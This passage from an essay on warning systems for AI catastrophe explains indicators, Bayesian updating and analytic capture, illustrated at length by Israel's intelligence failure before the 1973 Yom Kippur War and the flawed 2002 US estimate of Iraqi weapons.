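# Building warning systems for AI catastrophe that resist capture by a dominant threat narrative

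## What is a warning system, and how does one story come to dominate it?

A warning system is a set of people, indicators and procedures meant to detect a coming danger and move someone to act in time. The modern discipline dates from the Second World War and the early Cold War. Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 showed that a war could begin with no declaration, and long-range bombers and missiles then left countries less time to respond. The United States created offices devoted almost entirely to looking for signs that the Soviet Union and its allies were preparing to attack. Other fields have since borrowed the method. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies it to AI systems that might slip out of human control.

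These systems tend to fail in similar ways. After most major surprises, investigators find that the victim already had reports of what was coming. Shapira (2025), in *Early Warning Revisited*, a study by a retired Israeli intelligence colonel, notes that scholars mostly blame such failures on analysis rather than a shortage of information. The analysts had a story about how events would unfold, and they interpreted the reports based on that story.

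### From a list of dangers to a decision

A warning system works in steps. Someone lists possible dangers, and analysts work out what each would look like while it was still developing. Collectors search for those signs using satellites, intercepted messages, agents or newspapers. Analysts then assess what the collectors find and warn someone with the power to act, who decides what to do.

An indicator is an event that analysts list in advance as a sign that a given danger is developing. An indication is an observed event that matches an indicator. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues pair the terms with two questions: "What should we watch for?" and "What are we seeing happen?" During the Cold War, the National Indications Center, the American office responsible for warning of a Soviet attack, kept a list of 123 indicators. Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* describes the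 list, which included the movement of bombers to forward bases and the recall of Soviet scientists from visits abroad. Another indicator was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface ships, so when a Soviet bomber flew over the American carrier Constellation, the Center had an indication.

A warning system can fail at the first step because its list of dangers is too short. Ramsey and Boerner observed that the Center had focused mainly on one danger, a premeditated surprise attack by the Soviet Union on the United States, and that nobody had settled what the alternatives were. They proposed seven hypotheses, among them a pre-emptive strike, a guerrilla war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. They defined each by who attacks, where, with which forces and weapons, and against what targets. This scheme generated several hundred thousand conceivable hostile acts, too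 many to list in full, of which they thought fewer than fifty were plausible.

A good list of dangers can still come with poor indicators. Ramsey and Boerner had five people with experience of warning score 28 of the indicators against all seven hypotheses, from +2 for strong support to −2 for strong evidence against, on a chart much like the matrix that analysts now use to compare competing hypotheses. Ramsey and Boerner then averaged the scores for eight of the indicators, and the profiles for limited war and guerrilla war came out very similar. An analyst who sees such events learns that something is happening but not what it is. Useful indicators are diagnostic, meaning they are much more likely to appear under one hypothesis than under its rivals.

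Collectors look where analysts ask them to look. Bar (2024), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, calls this the "streetlight effect" in *7 October*, after the joke about a man who hunts for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Assessment can also fail if the people who hold the reports never compare notes. In 1962, one group of American analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin while another worked on Latin America. Until shortly before the United States detected Soviet missiles in Cuba, hardly anyone in either group saw that Soviet moves over Berlin and Soviet shipments to Cuba might be connected.

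Then someone has to speak up and be heard. The economist Thomas Schelling lists ordinary reasons for disaster in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, quoted at the start of SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). People assume that somebody else is taking care of the problem, they procrastinate, and they put off acting until they feel certain that the moment has come, "which is usually too late". An analyst with incomplete evidence has to choose between alerting a decision maker now and waiting to learn more while the crisis moves on, a choice that Blum and Paté-Cornell model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*. Officials make that choice harder when they insist on certainty. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, recounts a meeting at which American planners argued for more than ninety minutes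 about what an unambiguous warning of war would be, and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

Wohlstetter's book, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, also gave the field its best-known distinction, between signals, which are evidence of the danger that is coming, and noise, the irrelevant or misleading material around them. As Zarate and Sokolski (2009) recount in *Nuclear Heuristics*, she found that the Americans of 1941 had enough relevant materials and missed the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones". Signals that look unmistakable today were ambiguous then, some fitted badly with an attack on Hawaii, and good evidence supported all the wrong interpretations. But nobody can sort signals from noise without some idea of what is coming, so two analysts may classify the same report differently.

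A warning system can miss a danger, or it can raise a false alarm, which is a warning that no danger follows. A system that warns on thinner evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and these can lead to misses later. Schelling's list of the causes of surprise includes an alarm that has gone off so often that its owners disconnected it. It is also hard to judge whether a warning was a false alarm. If a warning leads a government to mobilise, and the mobilisation frightens off the attacker, the warning looks like a false alarm because no attack followed. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and failures.

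### How far a sign should move a judgment

Suppose a neighbouring country's army gathers on a border. It has done this before for exercises, and analysts put the chance of an attack at 2%. Then they learn that its commanders have cancelled all leave, which they judge five times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. How likely should they now think an attack is?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives an answer. Zlotnick, an analyst who took part in the CIA's research on the rule, writes it in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* as R = P × L. P is the odds of one hypothesis against another before the new evidence. L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing this evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. R is the revised odds. On the border, 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying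 by five gives 10 to 98, or about 9%. Then trucks start bringing live ammunition up from the depots, which is also five times likelier before an attack. The odds become 50 to 98, or about 34%. An attack is still less likely than an exercise, but about seventeen times likelier than when the troops arrived.

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis, one does not make the other more likely. If the second report had been a different agent's account of the same cancelled leave, the estimate should have stayed at 9%. The same rule lowers the estimate when an expected sign is missing. Suppose the neighbour would call up its reserves before 80% of attacks but only 10% of exercises. If analysts look for a call-up and find none, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 90, and the estimate falls from 34% to about 10%.

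The CIA tried this during a live crisis. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within the month. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the chance of an attack, and their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week in September they gave a new intuitive estimate and, separately, judged how probable that week's events would have been if an attack were coming and if it were not. A version of Bayes' theorem turned those judgments into a second estimate. For five of the six analysts the calculated estimate stayed below the intuitive one throughout, and no attack came. The trial shows little about the method's accuracy, because it covered only one crisis and any method biased towards low estimates would have done as well.

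Fisk thought the written record was more valuable. Before the experiment, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing as irrelevant while another had taken it as strong evidence against war. According to *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a CIA office later applied the rule for three years to situations that might lead to fighting.

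### Why analysts need a concept

The rule needs a starting figure, which new evidence can't supply. The 2% on the border came from past exercises, the neighbour's politics and a view of what its leaders want. In *Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, CIA veteran Richards Heuer writes that a mind-set "is neither good nor bad. It is unavoidable." Intelligence analysts work on questions where hard information is thin, and they fill the gaps with beliefs about how things normally go. *Combating Mindset*, an article from the CIA's in-house journal, adds that these beliefs are usually right, because most stable countries stay stable and most long-surviving leaders avoid disastrous gambles. But the beliefs also distort how analysts read new information.

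A prevailing concept is the set of shared premises an organisation's analysts use to judge whether a danger is likely. On the border, they might reason that the neighbour will not fight until its new bridging equipment arrives, and that because the equipment has not arrived, the troops are there for an exercise. A threat narrative is a looser, shared story about which danger is coming, from whom and by what route. The same analysts might all believe that if this neighbour ever strikes, it will fire missiles at the capital. A warning system is captured when it collects and interprets evidence only as one narrative or concept suggests. Writing about the Hamas attack of October 2023, Bar describes a conception that "served as the acid test for the validity of all signals", when the signals should have been used to test it.

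Nobody can work without a concept, so the sensible aim is one that evidence can overturn. The premise about bridges qualifies if somebody has written it down, is watching the deliveries, and asks from time to time whether the neighbour could attack without the bridges. An unstated premise is much harder to refute. Shapira draws on the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational surprise, in which a known enemy does something unexpected that still fits the victim's picture of the world, and fundamental surprise, in which that picture turns out to be wrong. Shapira wants warning systems to watch for signs that their own side's assumptions no longer hold, as well as watching the enemy, and wants commanders to help check those assumptions because many of them are their own.

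### Three routes to capture

The simplest way for one story to dominate is for analysts to leave a hypothesis off the list. If the analysts on the border are choosing only between an exercise and a show of force, attack has a starting probability of zero, and five times zero is zero. The cancelled leave and the ammunition will then make them steadily more confident that it is a show of force, and a reviewer checking their reasoning item by item would find no mistake. A subtler version of the problem arises when the list includes attack only as a full invasion. If the neighbour means to seize a single valley, many of the invasion indicators will never appear, and the analysts will count each absence as evidence that no attack is coming at all.

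Analysts can also have the right list and explain the evidence away. They attribute the cancelled leave to an exercise, and then the ammunition too. Each explanation sounds reasonable, since armies do cancel leave for exercises, but it ignores how much more often the sign appears before an attack than at other times. In effect, the analysts have set the likelihood ratio at one both times, so their estimate stays at 2% when the two signs should have raised it to 34%.

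Zlotnick shows why experienced people make this mistake. The "no attack" hypothesis covers several possibilities. As threats and alerts accumulate, analysts find it hard to believe they are watching a routine exercise, so they conclude instead that the neighbour is applying heavy pressure but will stop short of war. Troop movements are almost as likely in that case as before an invasion, so they no longer seem to be evidence of an attack.

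Analysts can reasonably explain warning signs as a bluff if they also raise their estimate of an attack as the evidence requires. Suppose they initially give activity on a border a 2% chance of being preparation for an attack, an 8% chance of being a bluff and a 90% chance of being a routine exercise. Two signs then appear, each five times likelier under an attack or a bluff than under an exercise. The chance of a bluff is now about 59%, an exercise 26% and an attack 15%. A bluff is the best explanation, but an attack is more than seven times as likely as before. Captured analysts would accept the bluff explanation and leave the chance of an attack at 2%. Honest analysts would look for evidence that distinguishes the two, such as stocks of blood arriving quietly at field hospitals, which a country that only wanted to frighten its neighbour would have little reason to pay for.

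Doubting the source has the same effect. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who in 1962 reported objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish found the refugees hard to believe. Some doubt was reasonable, because refugees can be wrong, but this doubt came from the belief that the reports should have tested. Doubting a source can also leave a lasting gap in the files, as Israeli officers learned after the 1973 war.

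The last way a story comes to dominate is by shaping what analysts collect. Analysts who expect an exercise ask for its timetable, the names of the visiting generals and the date the troops go home. Nobody asks about field hospitals or ammunition, so the analysts never learn of those two signs, and their estimate stays at 2% even though they apply the rule perfectly. Finding no call-up of reserves is evidence against an attack only if someone was in a position to see a call-up. If nobody was looking, the likelihood ratio is one, and an analyst who writes "no sign of a call-up" is mistaking a gap in collection for reassurance.

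An alarming story can come to dominate by the same three routes. Bar's list of intelligence failures includes an underestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991 and an overestimate of it in 2003. On the border, analysts convinced that war is coming may strike "exercise" off the list, count one cancelled leave three times because three agents reported it, or treat friendly statements as a trick. The last suspicion can be reasonable. The National Indications Center's list included both more belligerent Soviet propaganda and a sudden turn to softer themes, since an attacker might want to lull its victim. But an analyst who treats both as signs of war, and gives no weight to the absence of either, learns nothing from propaganda. As Zlotnick's remarks on the status quo explain, a reassuring story has one advantage over an alarming one. Tomorrow usually resembles today, so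 analysts who expect nothing to happen are right on most days.

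## Why did Israel fail to foresee the attack of October 1973?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. They wanted to recover land Israel had taken in the 1967 Six-Day War, mainly the Sinai peninsula, which runs up to the Suez Canal, and the Golan Heights on the Syrian border. Five Egyptian infantry divisions faced 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts along the canal, and 1,400 Syrian tanks faced 177 Israeli tanks on the Golan. By the ceasefire, Israeli troops had crossed the canal and were close to Damascus, but 2,656 Israelis had died.

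Israel depended heavily on early warning because reservists made up four-fifths of its army and commanders needed at least two days to get them to the fronts. The former CIA officer Bruce Riedel recounts in Brookings' *Enigma* that in 1972 military intelligence promised in writing that five or six days' notice was much more likely than two. On the day of the attack, the army learned at about 4:30 a.m. that war was coming, and it expected the fighting to start at 6 p.m. Yet Israel had an agent close to the Egyptian president, knew how the Egyptian army was organised and had obtained its plan for crossing the canal.

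### Two premises

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, found that military intelligence had clung to two premises that Israelis called "the conception". The first was that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its own airfields. The second was that Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked at the same time. An analyst who accepted both could conclude that Syria would not attack, however many tanks it massed on the Golan, because Egypt was short of bombers.

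The Egyptian premise rested on excellent evidence. In 1969 Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, offered his services to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and he kept his access when Anwar Sadat succeeded Nasser in 1970. He reported that Sadat would not fight until the Soviet Union supplied long-range bombers, to hit Israeli airfields, and Scud missiles, to deter attacks on Cairo by threatening Tel Aviv. In *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, the Israeli journalist Amir Oren (2023) stresses that analysts had a genuine account of Egyptian thinking, not one they had invented, and had only to keep checking it against what the Soviets delivered.

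Israeli leaders had broader reasons for calm. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, by Zaki Shalom of Tel Aviv's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a speech that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, gave to security officials in July 1973. Dayan spent little time on the military balance. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted quiet, that the Arab states were divided, and that Sadat was "a very weak leader". He said Egyptian units might open fire along the canal, but a planned, total war was "not on the horizon". Two years earlier, military intelligence had sent a sample of Sadat's handwriting to a graphologist, who judged his intelligence good but "fairly primitive".

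Sadat had changed his plans before Dayan spoke, deciding during 1972 to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. His army would cross the canal and hold a strip a few miles deep, within range of Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles that could keep Israeli aircraft off. He didn't need to retake Sinai by force, because even a modest success might bring in the superpowers and start negotiations. So the first premise was half right. Egypt did wait until it could counter the Israeli air force, but it planned to do so with missiles on its own side of the canal, while the analysts were watching for bombers.

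Marwan told the Mossad of the change after April 1973, reporting that Sadat now thought the anti-aircraft missiles would let his army cross and advance five miles. The premise was failing even on its old terms, since Soviet Scuds had reached Egypt by August. Oren describes an argument inside Israeli intelligence over whether the Scuds had arrived and whether Soviet crews controlled them, which ended with a judgment that Egypt probably could not use them yet. By then Sadat was no longer waiting for every weapon on the old list.

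Israeli leaders also had not conceived of the kind of war Sadat was planning. Dayan could picture shooting across the canal, or a total war, but not a massive crossing with limited aims. Similarly, according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, American analysts did not explore whether leaders might go to war for political ends even at the risk of losing.

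### The false alarm of May 1973

In April 1973 Marwan sent the Mossad a code word meaning that war was imminent, and he told its director, Zvi Zamir, that it would start in mid-May. Libya and Algeria were sending Egypt long-range aircraft of the kind Sadat had wanted. The director of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, told the cabinet that the chance of an attack was very small. The army called up some reservists and moved a few units forward anyway, but no attack came.

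Zeira had been right, and his analysts grew more confident. Yona Bendman, who headed the Egypt desk, testified that they played down the October build-up partly because they had correctly dismissed a similar one in May, as Bob reports in *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. Dayan seems to have drawn the same lesson. Earlier in the year he had disagreed with Zeira and thought Egypt was preparing to attack, but by July he was telling officials that total war was unlikely.

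Military intelligence deserved much less credit than it received for one correct forecast. Suppose it had put the chance of war in May at 2%, and a worried rival had put it at 30%. Peace was 98% likely on the first estimate and 70% likely on the second, so the absence of war favoured military intelligence by only 1.4 to 1. That gave anyone who had trusted the rival before May little reason to stop.

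The BESA Center (2020), an Israeli research institute, holds that Egypt and Syria had intended to attack in May and that Soviet pressure stopped them, which nobody in Israel knew. If that is correct, military intelligence was right that no attack would come but wrong about why, and the quiet month was no evidence that fear of the Israeli army was deterring Egypt. A visible clue was that many of the artillery units, the bridging equipment and the anti-aircraft missiles stayed near the canal after the Egyptian exercise ended, instead of returning to their bases.

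### The last two weeks

On the evening of 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see the prime minister, Golda Meir, though their countries were officially at war. He told her that a very sensitive source had reported the Syrian army in position to attack, and that he thought Egypt would join in. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran military intelligence's Jordan desk, listened from a back room and concluded that war with Syria and Egypt was near. Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, the head of research, called him an alarmist.

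The next day Zeira, Shalev and other officials dismissed the king's warning as vague and probably guesswork. Dayan agreed, but he still sent tanks from another armoured brigade to the Golan, a precaution that Brookings credits with saving the front. On 30 September the CIA passed on a further report from Hussein's source that five Syrian divisions were ready to attack, and the Israelis told the Americans not to worry.

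Air photographs of the Golan showed 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two. Israeli military intelligence assumed that Syria was preparing for another Israeli attack, because on 13 September Israeli pilots had shot down 13 Syrian fighters and lost one aircraft. The Syrians encouraged this interpretation by digging their tanks in as if to resist an attack, according to Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*.

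Shalev presented the explanation to Meir and a small group of officials on 3 October. Zeira was ill, and nobody had invited Zamir. Shalev also said the Egyptians were only exercising and reminded Meir that his service had been right in May. At the end, Meir shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down. The full cabinet was not due to meet until 7 October.

Egypt disguised its build-up as a military exercise, which it announced for 1 to 7 October. It called up reservists, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the canal. An exercise could explain all of these steps, and Egypt had held similar ones before. Its commanders kept the plan so secret that 95% of the Egyptian soldiers whom Israel later captured and questioned had learned of the war only on the morning it began.

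Some Israeli officers looked at the details and disagreed with the official view. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command, gave papers on Egypt's war preparations to his superior on 1 and 3 October, as Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts. His superior accepted the official view and disregarded the papers. The head of naval intelligence warned the navy's commander on 30 September.

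Then, on the night of 4 October, Israel learned that Soviet aircraft were evacuating the families of Soviet advisers from both Egypt and Syria. Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, had told the Soviet ambassadors that war was close. The evacuation was the fortnight's best evidence for telling a planned attack from a false alarm. An exercise could explain the troops on the canal, and fear of Israel could explain the tanks on the Golan, but neither gave Moscow much reason to rush families out of both countries at once. Israel also intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviets expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Zeira told a General Staff meeting that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed, according to minutes that Israel National News describes.

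Military intelligence responded on 5 October with a paper of 43 paragraphs, most of which read like a case for expecting war. In paragraph 40, the analysts conceded that Egypt's deployment looked like preparation for an attack, but they judged the probability of war to be low because they believed Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. They had no fresh evidence for this and were restating their first premise. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on high alert that day but did not call up the reserves.

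A warning from Marwan finally shifted the Israeli estimate from "low probability" to near certainty, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*. He telephoned the Mossad with the code word for war in the early hours of 5 October, and that night he told Zamir in London that the attack would come the next day, towards evening. He had guessed the date after hearing that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft to Libya. He took the hour from the war plans he knew, but Egypt and Syria had just settled on two o'clock. Marwan had also supplied the first premise, and no other source could have overturned it.

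### What the Agranat Commission found

Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, chaired a five-member commission that heard 58 witnesses and published a partial report on 1 April 1974. The commission gave three reasons for the failure. Military intelligence had held obstinately to a concept that was already obsolete. Zeira had promised the army that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and he had no grounds for such an absolute promise. His analysts had received many warnings but explained them away as a Syrian defensive deployment and an Egyptian exercise, although the size and position of the forces were unprecedented.

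Israeli commanders relied on the promise of advance warning, so they never prepared a detailed plan for regular troops to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack. They could have made such a plan while still believing war was unlikely, but the guarantee of notice made it seem unnecessary.

The commission also blamed the way intelligence was organized. Only the army's Intelligence Branch assessed it, so the chief of staff, the ministers and the prime minister all received a single estimate. The Mossad gathered reports and passed them on. It was "not an arm for assessment", Meir told her ministers the day after the commission's report came out, according to Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

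Witnesses and historians disagree about how much dissent the monopoly hid. Bendman testified that on 5 October most analysts still expected no war. By a later count, five of the six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. If that count is right, the ministers mistook the opinion of two or three officers for the judgment of the whole service.

The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts. It also proposed building up rival centres of assessment in the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry. It cleared Meir and Dayan of direct personal responsibility and left their political responsibility to parliament and the voters.

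Shlaim thought the commission had been partly misled by hindsight. It focused on the signals that later proved important and gave too little weight to the misleading ones, many of which Egypt and Syria had planted, such as newspaper stories about Soviet equipment rusting near the canal. His objection is stronger for the exercise and the dug-in tanks than for the evacuation, which puzzled even Zeira at the time.

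### Were the politicians to blame?

Many Israelis thought the commission had protected the government. When Elazar resigned, he told the cabinet that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different criteria. He had a point. The commission held that he should have asked for a partial call-up at the start of the week before the war, on evidence he already had, but it excused Dayan because his generals had not asked for one. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) also alleges a personal motive, that Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff on the commission, wanted to join Meir's cabinet.

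Oren argues more broadly that the intelligence estimate mattered less than the leaders' beliefs about the war. About 36 hours before the attack, he writes, Dayan and Elazar, and later Meir, began to treat war as possible whatever military intelligence thought. They held off calling up the reserves because they expected the standing army to stop any attack, and because acting on the signs of war three weeks before an election looked worse than waiting. Oren takes the real concept to be this confidence in the standing army, expressed in a slogan of the time, "The regulars will block."

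Much of the record supports him. According to Israel National News, Dayan testified that the forces in place, together with the air force, had seemed enough to hold off a first strike. Shmuel Even, in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, concludes that Dayan and Elazar both misjudged the risk that the regular army would struggle until the reserves arrived. On the morning of 6 October, after Marwan's warning, Dayan still opposed a general mobilisation. He may have doubted Marwan, but if he had feared that the line would break, he would hardly have waited for better proof.

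The two errors compounded each other. Suppose that calling up the reserves costs one unit of money and trouble. Suppose also that an attack does five more units of damage to an unprepared Israel than to a prepared one if the regulars can hold, and fifty more if they can't. A government that believes the first figure should mobilise only when the chance of war passes 20%. A government that believes the second should mobilise at 2%, so even an estimate of "low probability" would alarm it. Israel couldn't have fully mobilised for every small risk, since Egypt could have worn it out with repeated exercises, but the partial call-up that the commission wanted would have cost much less.

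Other parts of the revisionist case are weaker. Oren cites no document in which a minister gives the election as a reason for holding back. Meir did reject Elazar's proposal for a pre-emptive air strike, but she told her ministers that the United States might have given Israel nothing if it had fired first. The estimate did hold her back. Shalev reassured her on 3 October, but she ordered a large mobilisation within hours of Marwan's message. If the message had come three days sooner, she would probably have called up the reserves in time.

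The Israeli historian Kipnis (2023) goes back further, to Israel's refusal of an offer of negotiations, after which Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger put off any diplomatic push until after the Israeli election. This does more to explain why Sadat went to war than why Israel was surprised. But Sadat kept saying in public that he would fight if he had to, and INSS notes that Israeli leaders gave these speeches little weight. They had just turned down the alternative to war, so they had reason to take the speeches more seriously.

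### Why nothing corrected the concept

A concept can persist despite good evidence if nobody has the job of questioning it. Israeli analysts had stated their premise clearly, and they tracked deliveries of the weapons it named, including bombers they expected to arrive in 1974 or 1975. No one had the task of asking what Sadat would do if he couldn't wait that long. Shalev told the commission that he had reassessed the concept from time to time, but the commission found that his estimates had never departed from it. Zeira had inherited the concept when he took over the service a year before the war.

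Israel had a single intelligence assessor, so people who might have questioned its estimate had nowhere else to take their doubts. Marwan's news of Sadat's change of plan reached the Mossad, which had no authority to issue a rival estimate. The intelligence officer of Northern Command, who was watching the Syrians and expected war, never learned of Hussein's warning. Zeira's nephew, an intelligence officer, testified that he had to leave a meeting after refusing to withdraw a dissenting view. The United States collected its own intelligence, but when it agreed with Israel it was mostly repeating Israel's estimate. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, recalled the American attitude as "the Israelis know best".

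Zeira told the commission that certain secret means of collection were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong: "There is a concept, new facts must come and undermine it." The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), which draws on research by the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, describes them as battery-operated listening devices on telephone and cable lines buried in the sand outside Cairo. A few months before the war the Egyptians got hold of one, and after that only Zeira could authorise their use.

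In early October officers repeatedly begged Zeira to switch the listening devices on. Bar-Joseph writes that he refused until the morning of 6 October, while others say that he ran them for a few hours several days earlier and heard nothing unusual. Scholars and former officers think he refused because he did not expect an attack and would not risk the devices without one. His confidence in the concept thus kept him from using the devices he was counting on to show if it was wrong. He also refused to call up 100 to 150 reservists as extra listeners when the head of the signals unit asked for them, replying that intelligence was supposed to "calm the nerves of the country".

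The devices were off, so their silence was no evidence either way. But Dayan and Elazar believed they were on, and took the silence as a sign that Egypt was not about to attack. Neither man learned that the devices had been off until the commission investigated.

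## Can an alarming story mislead analysts as badly as a reassuring one?

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported to the president and Congress in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. American and allied troops invaded Iraq the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s and had not tried to make nuclear weapons since 1991.

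In 2002, American analysts explained away signs that a danger in Iraq did not exist, reasoning much as Israeli analysts had in 1973 when they explained away signs of a real attack. Two inquiries reconstructed the American analysts' reasoning. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, a panel President George W. Bush had appointed, published its *Case Study* in 2005.

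### An earlier miss

Analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they did not expect it to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and they estimated that it had at most 1,000 litres of biological agent. After the war they learned that it had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making about 30,000 litres of agent. Saddam Hussein's government had hidden documents and equipment and lied to United Nations inspectors.

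Analysts assumed that Iraq still had undeclared weapons and would build more when it could. The WMD Commission thought this a fair starting hypothesis, but found that it had "hardened into a presumption". In twelve years the agencies did not write a single paper on the hypothesis that turned out to be true, that Saddam had destroyed his weapons to escape economic sanctions. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish such an idea, even as a red-team exercise.

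### The aluminium tubes

The UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and the agencies had no agent of their own there to replace them. At the end of 2000 the agencies still saw no major step towards a nuclear weapon. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy many thousands of tubes made from a strong aluminium alloy.

The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Energy Department, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought they were more likely to be casings for a small artillery rocket, the Nasser 81. The Energy Department was right. Iraq had declared in 1996 that it made that rocket from the same alloy, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions. They would have made poor centrifuges, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of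 them to produce one bomb a year.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and the CIA stressed this when it told policymakers about the dispute. But the tubes could also work in a rocket, so the useful question was which purpose they suited better.

The Army's experts on conventional weapons gave the CIA false confidence by judging it highly unlikely that Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets. They thought the walls were too thick and the specifications too exact. Their two rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, although the Energy Department had published them a year earlier. A CIA officer suggested looking up the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When the CIA paid contractors to test the tubes, it did not invite the Energy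 Department. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the Senate committee's staff.

Analysts also counted neutral facts as evidence. They took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise version. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. But some of the evidence was puzzling even after the war, when the Iraq Survey Group wondered why Iraq had demanded such precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder ones made at home. It attributed this largely to bureaucratic confusion and engineers' fear of their superiors.

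The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but weakened its dissent by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It agreed partly because of a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. One of its analysts admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall judgment.

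### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities to evade inspectors. The service passed on what he said but would not let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports based on his statements. Analysts had previously judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in 2002 they wrote with "high confidence" that it did.

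Analysts had reasons to doubt Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 thought he had a hangover and found that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the path he said the vehicles used, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

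CIA analysts trusted Curveball because his account was detailed and technically plausible, and because three other sources seemed to confirm it. Each of those sources had provided only one report. The DIA declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, so analysts began using it again that July. Another retracted his story after the war.

In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball, and lost the argument to the analyst who knew his reports best. Nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, about these doubts before he relied on Curveball's reports in a speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had given Curveball too much weight because his stories were "consistent with what they already believed".

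### Judgments built on judgments

The agencies also estimated that Iraq might hold as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it made in the previous year. Much of the estimate was based on satellite photographs of a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical weapons. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and from the movements that it had made more.

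The Senate committee called it "layering" when analysts build each judgment on the one before and leave out the earlier doubts. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the trucks were a sign of chemical weapons. If they were, suppose there is a 70% chance that Iraq was shipping the weapons to its forces, and if it was, a 70% chance that it had recently made more. The chance that all three judgments are right is only 34%, but a reader who sees just the last one will think it is 70%.

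The agencies had also more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. The analysts did not know how much coverage had grown, so some of the increase in activity they reported may only have reflected the extra photographs. Some chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think that Iraq had few chemical weapons left. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

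### When finding nothing counts as proof

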